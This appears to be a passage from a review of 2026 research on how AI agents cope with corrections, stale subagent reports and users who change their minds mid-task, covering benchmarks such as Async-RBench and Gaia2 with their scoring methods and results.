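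With existing commercial models, this made responses 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy. The rule is a cautious form of provisional action. The agent doesn't need to estimate how likely its guess is to be right, because discarding a search wastes only some computation. But the rule also prevents the agent from making changes that are easy to undo, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation. This restriction matters little when the rest of the sentence will arrive within seconds, but much more when the user has gone to lunch.

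### Corrections in the middle of reasoning

A language model normally reads its input, thinks and then replies, so a message that arrives while it is thinking has to wait. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) ran several processes of the same model in parallel, with access to each other's reasoning as it developed, so that one process can take in new information while another keeps working. They used recent Qwen models without training them for this.

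In one test, the model started on each of 500 mathematics problems with a detail missing and received the detail after a set number of reasoning steps. In another, it had to answer a question about each of 513 pictures, which the experimenters had altered so that nobody could answer correctly from them. Partway through each question, they replaced the altered picture with the original and told the model that the picture had changed.

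The models could use both kinds of correction, but accuracy fell when the correction came later. It fell somewhat faster on questions about pictures, which needed less reasoning, so a late correction sometimes arrived after the model had answered. A late reply can therefore be less useful when the model works faster, as it was in the short agent jobs in the previous section.

These experiments are among the closest in this section to a late clarification from a person. But the model does not ask for the correction or know that one is coming, so it has no reason to pause. The results show whether a model can change course, but not whether it would have done better to stop and wait.

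Yakushev and colleagues also tested how soon an agent could stop collecting information. In 34 tasks, an agent read the logs of a running program as they appeared and looked for faults such as memory leaks. The table shows the results for the larger of two Qwen models.

| Agent | Correct answers out of 34 | Average share of the log before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, answering at the end | 21 | 100% |
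| Ordinary agent, free to answer early | 16 | 59% |
| Agent with parallel processes | 19 | 55% |

The agent with parallel processes answered after reading about half the log and got only two fewer tasks right than the agent that read all of it. With 34 tasks, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The agents faced the same tradeoff as the officials waiting for a better hurricane forecast, but the scoring did not penalize delay, so the results do not show whether the agents stopped at the right time.

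An agent can also fall behind because of its own reasoning. Before Yakushev and colleagues added an instruction to ignore unrelated problems, the larger model spent so long thinking about them that it could not keep up with the log, even though the log was up to date. Without the instruction, it got fewer than 10% of the tasks right.

### One late message and one stale one

Coding agents now often hand parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of the model working separately. By the time a subagent reports back, the main agent may have done work that the report contradicts, or the report may be out of date. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks built around such moments, 25 for each of eight situations. A control program normally holds back the important report until the main agent reaches a stage where the report's timing matters.

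For each report, Zeng and colleagues wrote a list, hidden from the agent, of what a good response should include:

- the changes that the report requires;
- the valid work that the agent should keep;
- the actions that it should avoid;
- the checks that it should run again.

The process score, from 0 to 1, is the average for whichever of these apply. The outcome score, also from 0 to 1, measures whether the work is in the right state at the end. The score for the response is

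100 × (process score + outcome score) / 2

An agent that ends the job before the report arrives scores 0.

In a task with a late but authoritative message, an agent that has to file an invoice has already checked the folder and a summary table when a subagent delivers the invoice's actual details. The list might have four requirements: correct the entry and save the attachment, keep the other records, avoid adding a second entry, and check the corrected record. An agent that does everything except the last check would have a process score of 3/4 and an outcome score of 1, for a total of 87.5. An agent that ignores the message would still get credit for keeping the other records and not adding a second entry, so it would have a process score of 1/2 and an outcome score of 0, for a total of 25.

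In one task with a stale message, the job is to fix a security flaw in web software. One subagent reports that it has rewritten the software's version history. Another then reports that its security patch has passed all its tests, but it ran them on versions from before the rewrite. The second report is newer but describes older code, as the subagent notes in it, and the version identifiers it lists no longer match the current ones.

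In the run that Zeng and colleagues describe, the main agent tested the current code itself. This is a sensible way to use a stale answer. The patch may still work, but the test results come from code that has since been replaced, so only a new test can show whether it does. Details that show an answer's age work like the timestamp a dispatcher might put on a description of the districts. Without them, the main agent could easily mistake the latest message for the most current one.

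### How well the agents responded

Nine models, most of them from 2026, attempted each task three times. Average response scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues scored two other responses at the same moments for three of the models. Recovery programs written for each task scored 96 to 99, so the lists were possible to satisfy. When each model continued without seeing the report, it scored only 4 to 16. The models therefore made some use of late reports, but much less than they could have.

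| Situation | Average response score |
|---|---|
| A slow subagent while computing resources are short | 60.7 |
| A report that changes the scope of the work | 57.5 |
| A stale report | 40.2 |
| Reports that conflict | 31.2 |
| A late but authoritative report | 29.1 |
| A partial report followed by a complete one | 21.3 |
| A subagent that fails | 12.2 |
| A report that arrives twice | 8.6 |

Eight of the nine models scored higher on stale reports than on late authoritative ones. The two situations use different tasks, and an agent that overlooks a stale report may do the right thing by accident, so these scores are not enough to conclude that the models are better at ignoring outdated information than at accepting corrections. The lowest scores are also hard to interpret, because they include zeros from runs that ended before the report arrived.

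Zeng and colleagues tested one possible remedy by telling three of the models to rebuild the plan for all remaining work after every report. This raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5 to 10.2% more model calls. Nobody checked whether the agents really rebuilt their plans, so the gains may have been small because the agents did not follow the instruction.

In a sample of 106 runs, the most common problem was unreliable checking, such as a test that prints a failure message but does not register as a failure. This suggests another explanation, and a new plan would not correct the problem. An agent might gain more from recording which work depends on which report, so that it knows what to redo and retest.

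### One report at a time or all together

Zeng and colleagues also tested two ways of delivering the reports to the main agent, either one at a time while it worked or all together after every subagent had finished. The agents completed 26.0% of the tasks when the reports arrived separately and 29.7% when they arrived together. All nine models did worse with separate delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points, and eight of them also used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

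Agents can go wrong when answers are delivered separately. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still had one of the two sets of plans. This ended the job and cancelled the subagent, so those plans never arrived. The system allowed this, but a simple check for pending questions before finishing would have prevented it.

In the other case, two models had to recover records from an encrypted database log. With joint delivery, they decoded the log first. With separate delivery, they opened the database before any report had come in, and later filled in records from assumptions. Both left one value at 100 that should have been 150. The subagents' reports did not contain the full answer in either version, so the agents did not fail for lack of a report. The difference was whether they looked at the evidence before acting. But these are single runs, so they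 can't establish that the delivery method caused the mistakes.

This comparison comes close to testing whether an agent should wait, though for other agents rather than for a person. The experimenters chose the method of delivery, and the success rate does not reflect how early the agent finishes. If a failed task is worth nothing and separate delivery lets the agent finish earlier, separate delivery is better when waiting for the last report would reduce the value of a success by more than about an eighth. Waiting for all the reports is probably better for a program that somebody needs by next week, but the lower success rate may be acceptable during an outage that gets worse every minute.

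### When the user has a change of mind

A late message from a person may also change the request itself. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 414 tasks in arithmetic, programming, database queries and tool use. A simulated user revealed each task over several messages. In one version, the user stated a requirement and the conversation simply continued. In the others, the user next asked two questions about the requirement, suggested a change and confirmed it, or suggested the same change and then dropped it.

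For example, a user who is buying four bags might suggest buying two instead. The total falls from $300 to $150 if the user confirms the change and stays at $300 if the user drops it. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct.

| Model | No interruption | Questions only | Change confirmed | Change dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 55.4% | 51.0% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
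| Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.0% | 60.9% | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1% | 54.1% | 62.1% | 58.2% |

On average, a change that the user dropped hurt performance more than one the user confirmed, even though dropping it left the task as it was. The rejected detail appeared in 60% of the final answers to tasks that models got wrong only after a dropped change, while the old requirement appeared in 31% of the answers that became wrong after a confirmed change. The models seem to have treated details as still applying because somebody had mentioned them.

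The size of the effect varies a good deal between models. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, lost almost 19 points when the user dropped a change. Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 3, and it did slightly better than usual when the user confirmed a change. Its lower score after the two questions comes almost entirely from the programming tasks, where it fell from 88% to 58%.

In a test with four of the models, four suggested changes that were rejected lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of questions. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation of the SWE-Clar results, that agents confuse assumptions they have dropped with requirements that still hold. Some wrong answers contained rejected details, which is more direct evidence of that confusion, though it comes from shorter tasks.

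When the user gave the whole task in one message, the models were correct 92% of the time, or 91% if the message already included the change. This suggests that, as a simple precaution, the agent can write out the complete current request after a change and work from that instead of from the conversation. Chen and colleagues used a related idea to train four models to answer from the full conversation as they would from a complete, up-to-date request, and average accuracy rose from 40% to 51%. For dropped changes, though, ordinary training on examples worked about as well.

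These tasks don't simulate the passage of time, and the change comes before the model has taken any step that would be hard to undo. The results therefore show how models update on new instructions, but not the harm caused by receiving them late. An agent that had already ordered the four bags would still have two too many on order, even if it understood that the user now wants two.

### Asking while the clock runs

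Gaia2 includes 160 scenarios in which the request is impossible, contradictory or open to more than one reading. In one, the user tells the agent to schedule an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. every day for six days and to ask about any conflicts. The agent should complete whatever is clear and report the problem.

GPT-5 handled 20.6% of these scenarios correctly with minimal reasoning, 39.6% with low and 51.9% with high. The high setting, which made it miss every timed task, also made it best at noticing when to ask. When a request is both urgent and unclear, an agent that reasons too little may not notice that it needs to ask, while one that reasons for too long may get the answer too late to use it.

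The scenarios do not show how an agent would manage this, because they end once the agent reports the problem, and the user never replies. The user has also told the agent to report such problems, so it does not have to judge whether a question is worth the interruption. These scenarios test whether agents notice that they need an answer, and the cab scenario tests whether they can keep to a cutoff set by someone else.

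The software behind Gaia2 could support a test of the whole decision. It has one mode in which an agent waits for the user's reply and another in which it carries on, and it has tools for sleeping until a set time or until the next notification. An experimenter could give an agent an ambiguous request with a real deadline, let the user reply after an unpredictable delay, and vary how fast the stakes fall. The agent would then have to decide for itself when to stop waiting.
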